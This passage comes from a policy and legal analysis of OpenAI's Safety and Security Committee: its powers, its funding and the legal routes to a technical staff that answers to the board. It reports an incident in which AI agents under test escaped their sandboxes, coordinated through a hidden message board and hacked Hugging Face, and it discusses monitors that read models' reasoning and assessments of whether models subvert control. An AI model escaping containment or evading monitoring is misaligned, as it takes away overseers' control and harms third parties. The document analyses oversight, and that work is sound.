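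The right has to be "consistent with current practice", which could narrow it. If the committee's practice had been to review finished models shortly before release, the company could argue that it needs no approval during training and testing. Settling the question would require seeing the contract.

Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to stay off the company's board but lets the chair attend all of that board's meetings. The chair receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it sends them about safety. This right is useful, but if managers do not tell the company's board about a problem, paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to hear about it either.

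The committee's best-known power, in paragraph 11, is to require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. A board could weaken an ordinary safety committee by rewriting its charter without telling anyone outside.

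To use this power against a model that has passed the company's tests, the directors need some reason to think the tests missed something. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, paragraph 11 gives the committee formal authority, but its real authority depends on whether it can form its own view. If managers supply all the evidence, the committee will usually end up agreeing with them.

### Paragraph 13 and the audit committee's funding clause

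Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. These include access to AI models, advanced research and the company's employees. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the view of the Foundation's board prevails. The two sides must put these terms in a contract, the Support and Services Agreement, which the company cannot end without the Foundation's written consent.

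This resembles the funding clause in Rule 10A-3, the SEC's rule on audit committees, because management does not make the final decision in either case, though the details differ a good deal.

| | Audit committee under Rule 10A-3 | OpenAI Foundation under paragraph 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is needed | The committee | The Foundation's full board, if it disagrees with the company |
| What the company must supply | Money for advisers, the outside auditor and ordinary administrative expenses | Services and resources, including access to models, research and employees |
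| Who chooses the people | The committee chooses its advisers | Not specified |
| Limit | "Appropriate" funding | What the Foundation "reasonably requires" |
| Who can enforce it | The stock exchange, by threatening to delist the company | The Foundation through its contract, and the attorney general through the agreement |

Suppose the SSC wants three engineers to examine safety test records and run their own tests on an unreleased model, but the company offers one engineer for two days a week. An audit committee could hire outsiders at the company's expense, but might struggle to get them access to the model. The SSC would have less trouble getting access, because paragraph 13 expressly covers it, but more trouble getting staff. It would have to persuade the Foundation's board that the Foundation reasonably requires three engineers, and the engineers it gets may be the company's own. Those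 engineers would later return to their managers at the company, who would still decide their pay and promotion.

The Foundation's board also has conflicts of interest in judging such a request. As of October 2026, nine of its 11 members were also directors of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who opposed the reorganization, listed six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The list includes only one of the four people OpenAI named to the SSC in 2024, D'Angelo, who is there because Quora is a large customer. The directors who decide what the committee gets therefore have closer ties to the business than the committee's members do.

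Paragraph 13 of the agreement requires the company to support the Foundation if the Foundation needs support. The Foundation does not have to ask for support or pass any of it on to the SSC, so directors can leave this right unused, as they can with an audit committee's hiring power. Critics sometimes overstate what the agreement requires. For example, *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published for the agreement's first anniversary, states that the agreement requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource the SSC.

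The power in paragraph 20 is much closer to the classic hiring power, but it belongs to the attorney general, who may hire experts "in his/her sole discretion" and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost. These experts can review only transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move of its headquarters out of California, so the attorney general could not use paragraph 20 to charge the Foundation for an expert to examine a dangerous model.

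Delaware's attorney general hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review the reorganization, but neither the California agreement nor Delaware's summary of its own commitments expressly gives the SSC a right to hire anyone. The officials who negotiated these terms may have thought such a right unnecessary, since the Foundation is a separate organization with its own money and can presumably hire whom it likes.

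### Documents that OpenAI has not published

At least three documents could establish what the committee has. The first is the resolution of September 2024. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) asked OpenAI to release it, and the coalition repeated the request in September 2026. The second is the contract containing the SSC's approval right, which the company had to send to the attorney general but did not have to publish. The third is the Support and Services Agreement.

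OpenAI has also not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The definition affects more than the approval right, because the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits, when deciding such matters.

The company must report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the first report had not yet appeared but was due soon. The coalition wanted the report to include figures for the SSC's funding, staff and access to technology, and to state whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. The agreement requires none of these details, so the company could comply without revealing whether the committee has ever hired an adviser.

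A stock market listing might lead OpenAI to disclose more, though probably about its audit committee rather than its SSC. *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) reports that the company filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026. If OpenAI Group lists its shares, the law will give its audit committee, but not the SSC, the power to hire its own counsel and experts. The SSC belongs to a nonprofit that has no shares to list.

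### Two formal delays and no visible staff

The committee's use of its powers was secret for its first two years. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until the company had reduced certain risks. He would not say whether it had ever done so (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

He had to say more in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the committee had met no pushback.

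This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown. Kolter was under oath, and a committee that approved everything automatically would not keep asking for more data. But he did not identify the models, the risks or the length of the delays, at least in the passages the coalition quotes. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, but it could equally mean that the delays were short and cost little.

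The testimony concerns the power to delay releases and does not show that the committee had its own experts. The extra data presumably came from the company. Kolter can judge such data better than most directors, so the case for independent advisers is harder to make at OpenAI than at Marlow Instruments, where none of the directors could have tested a scanner. But he also has a university department to run, and an expert who sees only the results of a test will have trouble noticing a flaw in how it was conducted.

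The coalition found "no public evidence" that the Foundation had any employees dedicated to overseeing the company. In March 2026, nearly five months after the reorganization, the Foundation announced its first full-time hires, who were to work on grants and general operations. As of September, it still had no chief executive. In November 2025, the coalition had called for the SSC to have full-time staff and consulting experts, arguing that part-time directors could not oversee thousands of employees alone.

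These critics want OpenAI to look under-resourced, and they could see only what it had made public. Under paragraph 13, the company could have lent the committee several engineers without announcing it. The committee could also have taken outside advice that is not yet public. The finding is strong evidence that OpenAI has not advertised a staff for the committee, but weaker evidence that the committee has none.

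Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also suggests that the SSC has no technical staff. Asked whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. That reading is a little harsh, because the question was about research, not oversight. But if the SSC had a technical staff, it would have been natural for Taylor to mention it in his answer.

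A lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The coalition valued the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year starting in March 2026. Twenty engineers at $1 million each would take up 2% of that budget.

### The committee's role after the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task by themselves, on isolated computers called sandboxes that were meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them got out, coordinated with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

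According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first agent left a message for others on an internal server on May 12. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On July 5 the company opened a security incident because the server had crashed, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. The company repaired the server and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and announced it the next day.

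In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised a thorough review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, assessed why the models had behaved that way. OpenAI described all three as working with the company.

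At OpenAI, managers investigated their own department and reported to the directors, whereas at Enron and WorldCom the directors hired investigators, who then questioned managers. OpenAI had good reasons to start this way, since its engineers knew the systems and first had to find and close the agents' escape routes. METR and Redwood also published their own report, which made it harder for OpenAI to suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

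However, OpenAI has not explained what the committee's oversight consisted of. The committee might have chosen the outside experts and set their questions, or it might have listened to presentations. OpenAI's long account of its findings in August does not mention the committee. In that account, OpenAI promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it" but does not give directors a part in either decision. It also describes a pause in some of its training but does not say whether the committee asked for it.

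The incident exposed a limit of the SSC's power, which centers on releases. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review before launch would not have covered it. The SSC's authority over "model development" ought to extend to such tests, but the directors would first have to know there was something to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood the danger, so they could not have explained it to the directors.

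A technical staff working for the committee might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own employees saw the warning signs from May, and a board engineer reading the same records might also have failed to see how serious they were. An engineer who did recognize the warning would have provided a second way for it to reach the directors.

A better argument for giving the committee its own engineer comes from a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company uses software to read its models' written reasoning and flag suspicious plans, but it was not running this software on the tests in question. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. An engineer who worked for the committee could have asked every month which tests lacked monitoring. The engineer would have needed access to the company's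 systems and some persistence, but not the ability to spot an attack in progress. A committee is unlikely to hire an outside firm for this kind of recurring check until something has gone wrong.

In November 2026 California sued both the company and the Foundation, which the SSC is part of. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other developers having the same problem would not answer the complaint about oversight at OpenAI.

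### A new member and a letter from dismissed researchers

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded an alignment research center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment met the requirement in paragraph 14 for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

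In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but cautioned that these numbers were his own beliefs, not results from a precise model. He hoped to bring the committee "expertise and assistance".

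At least two committee members, Christiano and Kolter, could read a technical report and find its weak points. They are also more likely than a banker or a lawyer to know when they need a specialist, which makes occasional advisers more useful. But their expertise does not replace a staff, because neither can spend every week checking which tests the company is monitoring. Christiano announced no plan to give up his government post, and the Foundation's announcement does not mention staff for either of them.

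A month later the committee received a letter from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They urged OpenAI to keep its promises to outside assessors and wanted clear rules on what employees may share. Some of those assessors began work inside the company in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

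According to the letter, several versions of events were circulating. The researchers deny that they overstepped their roles in dealing with outsiders or leaked a story about OpenAI's model designs to the press. Outsiders have no good way to tell which version is right, because the evidence consists of internal messages and policies the company was still writing at the time.

The letter matters to the SSC in any case, because the committee learns much of what it knows from OpenAI's safety teams. If those employees become more cautious, the committee will hear less and may not notice. The dispute would also suit a traditional independent adviser. A law firm working for the committee could read the messages, interview the people involved and report on whether the company had applied its rules fairly. Doing this would be awkward for the company's own lawyers, who would be reviewing management's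 decision.

### Other developers

Most of what is known about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became public because two attorneys general negotiated with the company and Musk sued it. For other developers, the listing rules are a starting point.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed on Nasdaq, so their audit committees can hire lawyers and experts at the company's expense. This applies at Meta even though Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. These audit committees could hire an AI specialist if they needed one for their own duties, for example to judge whether a model's failures might lead to large legal claims. A separate AI safety committee, whether at these companies, at Anthropic or at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, would depend on its charter for this power.

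Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that appoints some of the company's directors. Because the Trust is not an audit committee, Rule 10A-3 does not entitle it to advisers or money, so it relies for these on its own terms and its agreements with the company. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, closes with a commentary from the Trust. This lets the trustees comment in public, but they would need advisers or staff to check the company's statements for themselves.

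| Body | Where a hiring power would come from | What is public about its use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The unpublished resolution of 2024, or the Foundation's general authority | Two formal requests to delay models; no staff announced as of September 2026 |
| Audit committees at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Rule 10A-3, through Nasdaq's rules | No duty to disclose advisers |
| A committee on AI safety at Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceXAI | Its charter, if the board includes the power | No duty to disclose advisers |
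| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own terms and its agreements with Anthropic | A commentary in the company's 2026 report |

An AI developer's board could write a safety committee charter as strong as the one for Goodyear's compliance committee or as weak as the one for Southwest Airlines' safety committee. Either charter would let the company say that a committee of directors oversees safety.

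## Legal routes to a technical staff that answers to the board

A committee with the power to hire advisers can keep the same engineers for years as contractors. To make them employees, the board must make a further decision, because a committee is part of the company and cannot employ anyone in its own name. None of the American rules on committees forbids this. The harder problem is that whoever creates a board technical staff can usually abolish it, so the legal route matters at least as much as the wording of the power.

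### From adviser to employee

Suppose the charter of Marlow Instruments' product safety committee copies the wording of Rule 10A-3, and the committee wants a medical physicist to check the company's scanners every week. The wording does not limit how long an adviser may serve, so the committee can hire her on a one-year consulting contract and renew it every January. The committee sets her fee, and no executive can dismiss her.

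But employment law may treat someone who works full-time in Marlow's laboratory with Marlow's equipment as an employee, whatever her status under the contract. The contract also gives her no right to see the scanners' code, which the head of engineering has already refused to show to an outsider.

If she becomes an employee, her employer is Marlow. By default, the human resources department will set her pay and an executive will review her work, but the board can have the committee do both. The board can remove any doubt about whether "advisers" includes employees by copying the wording of the SEC's 2004 rule for mutual funds, which names employees separately from advisers and experts.

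Independent fund directors have had the authority to hire their own staff for more than twenty years and seem to have rarely used it, so written authority alone is unlikely to give a board a staff. The routes below differ in who can take the staff away, who pays for it and who can make a reluctant company comply.

| Route | Who creates it | Who can revoke it | Does it reach unlisted companies? | Who sets the budget | Who enforces it |
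|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee charter | The board | The board | Yes | The committee, if the charter says so | The board |
| Contract | The company and a separate body, such as a foundation | Both parties together, or one alone if the contract allows it | Yes | Whoever the contract names | The other party, in court |
| Settlement with a regulator | The regulator and the company, often with a court's approval | The regulator or the court | Yes | The settlement's terms | The regulator and the court |
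| Listing standard | An exchange with the SEC's approval, or the SEC on Congress's instructions | The exchange with the SEC's approval, unless Congress required the standard | No | The committee, if the standard follows Rule 10A-3 | The exchange, by threatening to delist |
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | The same legislature, or a court that finds it invalid | Yes, if the legislature wants it to | Whoever the statute names | A regulator, an attorney general or the courts |

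### Charters and contracts

The quickest route is a committee charter. A board could authorize a staff this way at its next meeting, but it could reverse the decision just as quickly. A company can make reversal harder by writing the committee into its certificate of incorporation, which directors cannot amend without a shareholder vote. Facebook (now Meta) agreed to do this for a privacy committee in 2019, according to JD Supra. If a founder holds most of the votes, this protects the committee from the board but not from the founder, unless the certificate also requires more votes for an amendment than the founder has.

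A contract needs a party outside the company. Marlow's safety committee could not sue Marlow for breaking a promise to fund the physicist, because the committee and the company are the same legal person. OpenAI's structure avoids this problem because the SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which already has a contract for the company's services and resources. The Foundation and the company could add a schedule to that contract that fixed the number of engineers, listed the systems they may use and let the committee appoint them. This would not require a new law or a regulator's permission. The weakness is that most of the people who would enforce the contract for the Foundation are also directors of the company.

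Public promises are weaker than contracts. In September 2026, OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*), but that gives nobody a right to sue.

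### The settlement with Facebook

The nearest American precedent for employees whom management cannot remove comes from a privacy case. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order on how it handled users' information. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also required Facebook to create a privacy committee of independent directors who were able to, among other things, "read and understand data protection and privacy policies". This is a modest standard, but the NYSE's rules for audit committees require expertise only in finance.

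An FTC order required Facebook to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy program. A board committee approves them, and only that committee can remove them, "not Facebook's CEO or Facebook employees", as the FTC put it. The order also protects the committee's members, because a chief executive who could dismiss them could weaken their control over the officers. According to the FTC (2019), shareholders can remove a member for acting in good faith on the committee only by a two-thirds vote, a larger share than Mark Zuckerberg controlled.

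The committee has less control over the outside assessor, who checks whether the privacy program works. Facebook selects the assessor and the FTC approves the choice. According to the FTC's fact sheet, the committee can remove the assessor, but only with the agency's approval. The assessor reports to the committee every quarter, according to Hunton, and the two must also talk without managers present.

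This is a mixed precedent for a board technical staff. It shows that a company can operate with employees whom only a board committee may dismiss, and the fund rule did not go that far. But the compliance officers run the program themselves, so they are closer to managers with protected jobs than to engineers who check managers' work. The assessor does the checking, and the FTC did not trust either the company or its directors to act alone on that part.

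A settlement is durable because the company cannot end it. In Facebook's case the court kept jurisdiction over the order, and the Justice Department got the same right as the FTC to approve the assessor. But a regulator needs a violation, or at least a plausible accusation, before a company will agree to such a settlement. Facebook's history also shows that a company under an order may break it.

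*OpenAI Report Card* notes that the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. California has also sued OpenAI. Either matter could end in a settlement, and officials could ask for a technical staff that answers to the board as one of its terms.

### Why the SEC cannot simply require it

The listing standards already give audit committees a budget for advisers, but the SEC probably cannot extend those standards to safety committees unless Congress authorizes it.

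The reason is a dispute about shareholders' votes. In 1984 General Motors announced a plan to issue shares with half a vote each, although the New York Stock Exchange required one vote per share. The exchange did not enforce its rule and later proposed to relax it. The SEC responded in 1988 with a rule barring exchanges from listing companies that took away existing shareholders' voting power. The Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' chief executives, sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990).

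The case depended on two powers in section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act. Under section 19(b), an exchange proposes a change to its rules and the SEC approves or rejects it. Under section 19(c), the SEC can change an exchange's rules itself, but only to ensure that the exchange is fairly run, to make its rules conform to the Act, or to further the Act's purposes. The SEC argued that fair shareholder voting was one of those purposes. The court replied that Congress had been concerned mainly with disclosure, so that shareholders would have honest information when they voted, and had left state law to decide how power was divided inside a company.

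The court worried that if "fair corporate suffrage" justified this rule, as the SEC argued, it would also justify federal rules on independent directors, audit committees and much else. The SEC could then write a national corporate law by "using access to national capital markets as its enforcement mechanism". A requirement that every listed AI developer employ engineers for its board would look much like the regulation the court had in mind.

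Sarbanes-Oxley avoided this obstacle for audit committees because Congress told the SEC to make the exchanges act. Congress has given no such instruction for safety committees. The SEC could perhaps require companies to disclose whether their safety committees have staff, since disclosure is closer to the purpose the court accepted.

An exchange could still propose its own standard, but that has become riskier. In December 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's proposed board diversity rules, holding that they had too little to do with the Act's purposes. An exchange would have a better argument for a rule on safety staff if it tied the rule to risks that investors need to know about. It would also risk driving large AI companies to a competitor.

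### Statutes and the EU's code

A statute can cover unlisted companies. The 1991 law on large banks' audit committees did so by applying to banks with assets above a threshold. For AI developers, the threshold could be based on annual revenue or the computing power used to train a model.

Congress has the clearest authority to pass such a law. State legislatures are more limited. The D.C. Circuit has quoted the Supreme Court's view that state law generally governs a corporation's "internal affairs", which in practice means the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Delaware could therefore require its corporations to give safety committees a staff. If California required the same of a Delaware corporation, the company would argue that California was regulating internal affairs governed by Delaware law. California would do better to write the rule as a safety requirement for anyone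 developing dangerous models in the state.

California already regulates the largest developers through its Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document under that law, describes its "technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. The law requires companies to explain how they govern themselves, but not to give their boards a staff. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California's governor to strengthen the law with independent audits and other measures. A bill that does this could also require a technical staff that answers to the board.

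The European Union has come closest to asking for resources as well as authority. The safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is for developers of the most advanced models. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for instance to a board committee, and to give those responsible appropriate resources, including people, money, information and computing power. Of these resources, Rule 10A-3 guarantees an audit committee only money, and the fund rule guarantees directors none, though it permits them to hire staff and advisers.

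However, the code does not give the committee the right to choose its staff. A company could assign its SSC two engineers from the safety department, who would still report to that department's head, and argue that it had complied. "Appropriate" is also vague, and the company makes the first judgment about what it means. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, although signatories can use the code to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI presents the same framework as its public summary under the code. An outsider could start testing the resource provisions by asking each signatory how many people work for its oversight committee.

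### What the clauses would have to cover

The SEC wrote its 2004 fund rules partly because, in its words, a fund adviser has a "monopoly over information about the fund". AI developers have a similar monopoly, and a board's authority to hire employees does not end it.

Logs (automatic records of what models and the people running them did) may be more useful than the models themselves. Someone questioning a finished model would not have found the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another before the Hugging Face attack. The staff also needs computing power, because a serious test of an advanced model means running it many thousands of times. If the committee had to request each run, it would in effect need management's permission to test the model.

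Security is management's best reason for refusing to give the board's staff access to unreleased models. Each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or a hacker could impersonate, and the board might add ten. The board's staff should therefore follow the same rules as other employees with the same access, but the security department should not have the final say on its own refusals.

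OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 illustrates why dismissal needs its own clause. Koch quotes OpenAI's explanation that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak and colleagues reply that conduct considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Whoever is right, a board engineer in the same position should answer to the committee under written rules.

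Pay can also compromise the staff, even if the committee sets it. An engineer who owns many of the company's shares loses money when the committee delays a profitable model. Paying entirely in cash would remove that conflict but make recruiting harder, because competitors offer shares.

If the committee's law firm hires the engineers, legal privilege may protect some of their work, but the committee then has trouble publishing it without giving up that protection. For safety work, routine reports without privilege seem better, since a hazard that nobody writes down is easy to forget, and the company can ask its lawyers for separate advice on the legal implications of a finding.

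A charter could deal with these problems as follows.

| Problem | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Employment | The committee may employ technical staff as well as retain advisers. It decides how many it needs and directs their work. The company pays the cost that the committee determines. |
| Models and logs | The staff may use any model, including one the company does not plan to release, and may read the records of any training run, test or internal use without asking the team concerned. |
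| Computing | The company reserves computing power for the staff. If the committee and management cannot agree on the amount for a year, the previous year's amount continues. |
| Security | The staff follows the same vetting and handling rules as other employees with equivalent access. The head of security may refuse access only in writing and for reasons of security, and the committee decides any dispute within five working days. |
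| Dismissal and pay | Only the committee may appoint, discipline or dismiss the staff and set their pay, which does not depend on revenue, release dates or the share price. It gives written reasons for any dismissal. |
| Privilege and publication | The staff records test results separately from legal advice. The committee publishes a summary every year. Management may propose redactions, the committee decides on them, and the summary states whether they affect its conclusions. |
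| Revocation | The board may weaken these clauses only after 90 days' public notice. |

The computing clause needs a starting figure to serve as the default if there is a dispute in the first year. The revocation clause would not stop a determined board, which could repeal the notice period along with the other provisions. To make the notice period binding, a company would have to put it in a contract or the certificate of incorporation.

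### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has tried a different approach, in which outsiders work inside the company for a time. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated a new OpenAI model in June 2026, the company's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

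| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
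| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

Management, not the SSC, engages these assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

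Under this arrangement, disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and the SSC. If that fails, Transluce can also approach the SSC directly. The SSC will receive the complete findings, including whatever the public version leaves out. This is the first publicly known arrangement under which the SSC gets full technical findings from people who do not work for OpenAI.

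Giving a board committee the full text of outside assessments could make a large difference, because companies remove a great deal before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Outside readers therefore know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but a committee with the full text could judge that evidence for itself.

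Critics focus on access. In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

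OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, but he also thinks the program falls short of what Altman promised and considers Goodfire's part close to ordinary contract work. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

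The complaint about messages seems the most serious. An assessor who reads only the test results OpenAI has selected would probably not discover that employees had noticed a problem their leaders did not understand, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. Reading employees' messages to each other might reveal it. But few companies would show outsiders all their internal messages, and employees might write less if they knew outsiders were reading. It would be easier to give access to a member of the board's own staff, who is bound by the same duties as everyone else at the company.

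### What a staff would cost

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness" to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Ten people at that salary would cost $5.55 million a year, or about 0.011% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which The Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026.

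Equity and computing would add a lot, and computing might well cost more than the people. But even if they raised the total twentyfold, to $111 million, the staff would cost only about 0.22% of revenue. At a developer with $100 million in revenue, the ten salaries alone would be 5.55% of revenue, which is a good reason for any statute to exempt small companies or let them share a staff.

The largest developers are limited by a shortage of skilled people. Someone who can find flaws in an advanced model's training could instead be preventing them on the company's safety team. If a board committee hired ten such people from that team, it would know more about the company but would make the company somewhat less safe.

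### Staff, outside evaluators or regulators

People who want the committee to hire now can point out that it needs at most the board's permission. Waiting for a law or settlement means waiting for harm, as at Facebook. The assessors' reports would also give a staff work to do. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027, and the SSC will then have an unredacted technical report and perhaps a list of disputes over access. The SSC's members have other jobs, but a single engineer could check in March whether the company had fixed what Transluce found and read the commercially sensitive evidence that developers will not let outsiders publish.

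Those who prefer outside evaluators can reasonably reply that outsiders can tell the public what they find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the danger arose much earlier, and that evaluators therefore need access equivalent to an employee's. An evaluator with that access has an advantage over a board's employee because it can work at several developers and recognize when one of them is unusually careless. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work as essential, and a board's employee would rarely have such a right. But evaluators have to leave when the agreement ends, and they need the company's goodwill to come back, even if they decline payment,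 as Transluce has.

One argument for regulators is that a board's employee still works for the company. The clauses above can keep managers from dismissing the engineer, but they cannot make the directors listen. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members, personally owns equity in Cerebras, a firm with a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. If directors with such interests ignore a warning, the engineer can only resign or become a whistleblower. A regulator can demand documents, impose fines and go to court. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that under voluntary arrangements a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. OpenAI was slow to disclose several of its incidents, which supports his argument.

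Regulators, however, have trouble doing the daily work themselves. Few government agencies can match a salary of $555,000, and an inspector who visits twice a year has the same problem as a part-time director. The FTC made Facebook appoint people to run its privacy program, gave a board committee control over their dismissal, and kept a veto over the outsider who checked the program. An order or statute for AI developers could follow the same pattern. The committee would choose its own engineers, and the regulator would be entitled to hear from them if the committee dismissed one or overruled a warning.
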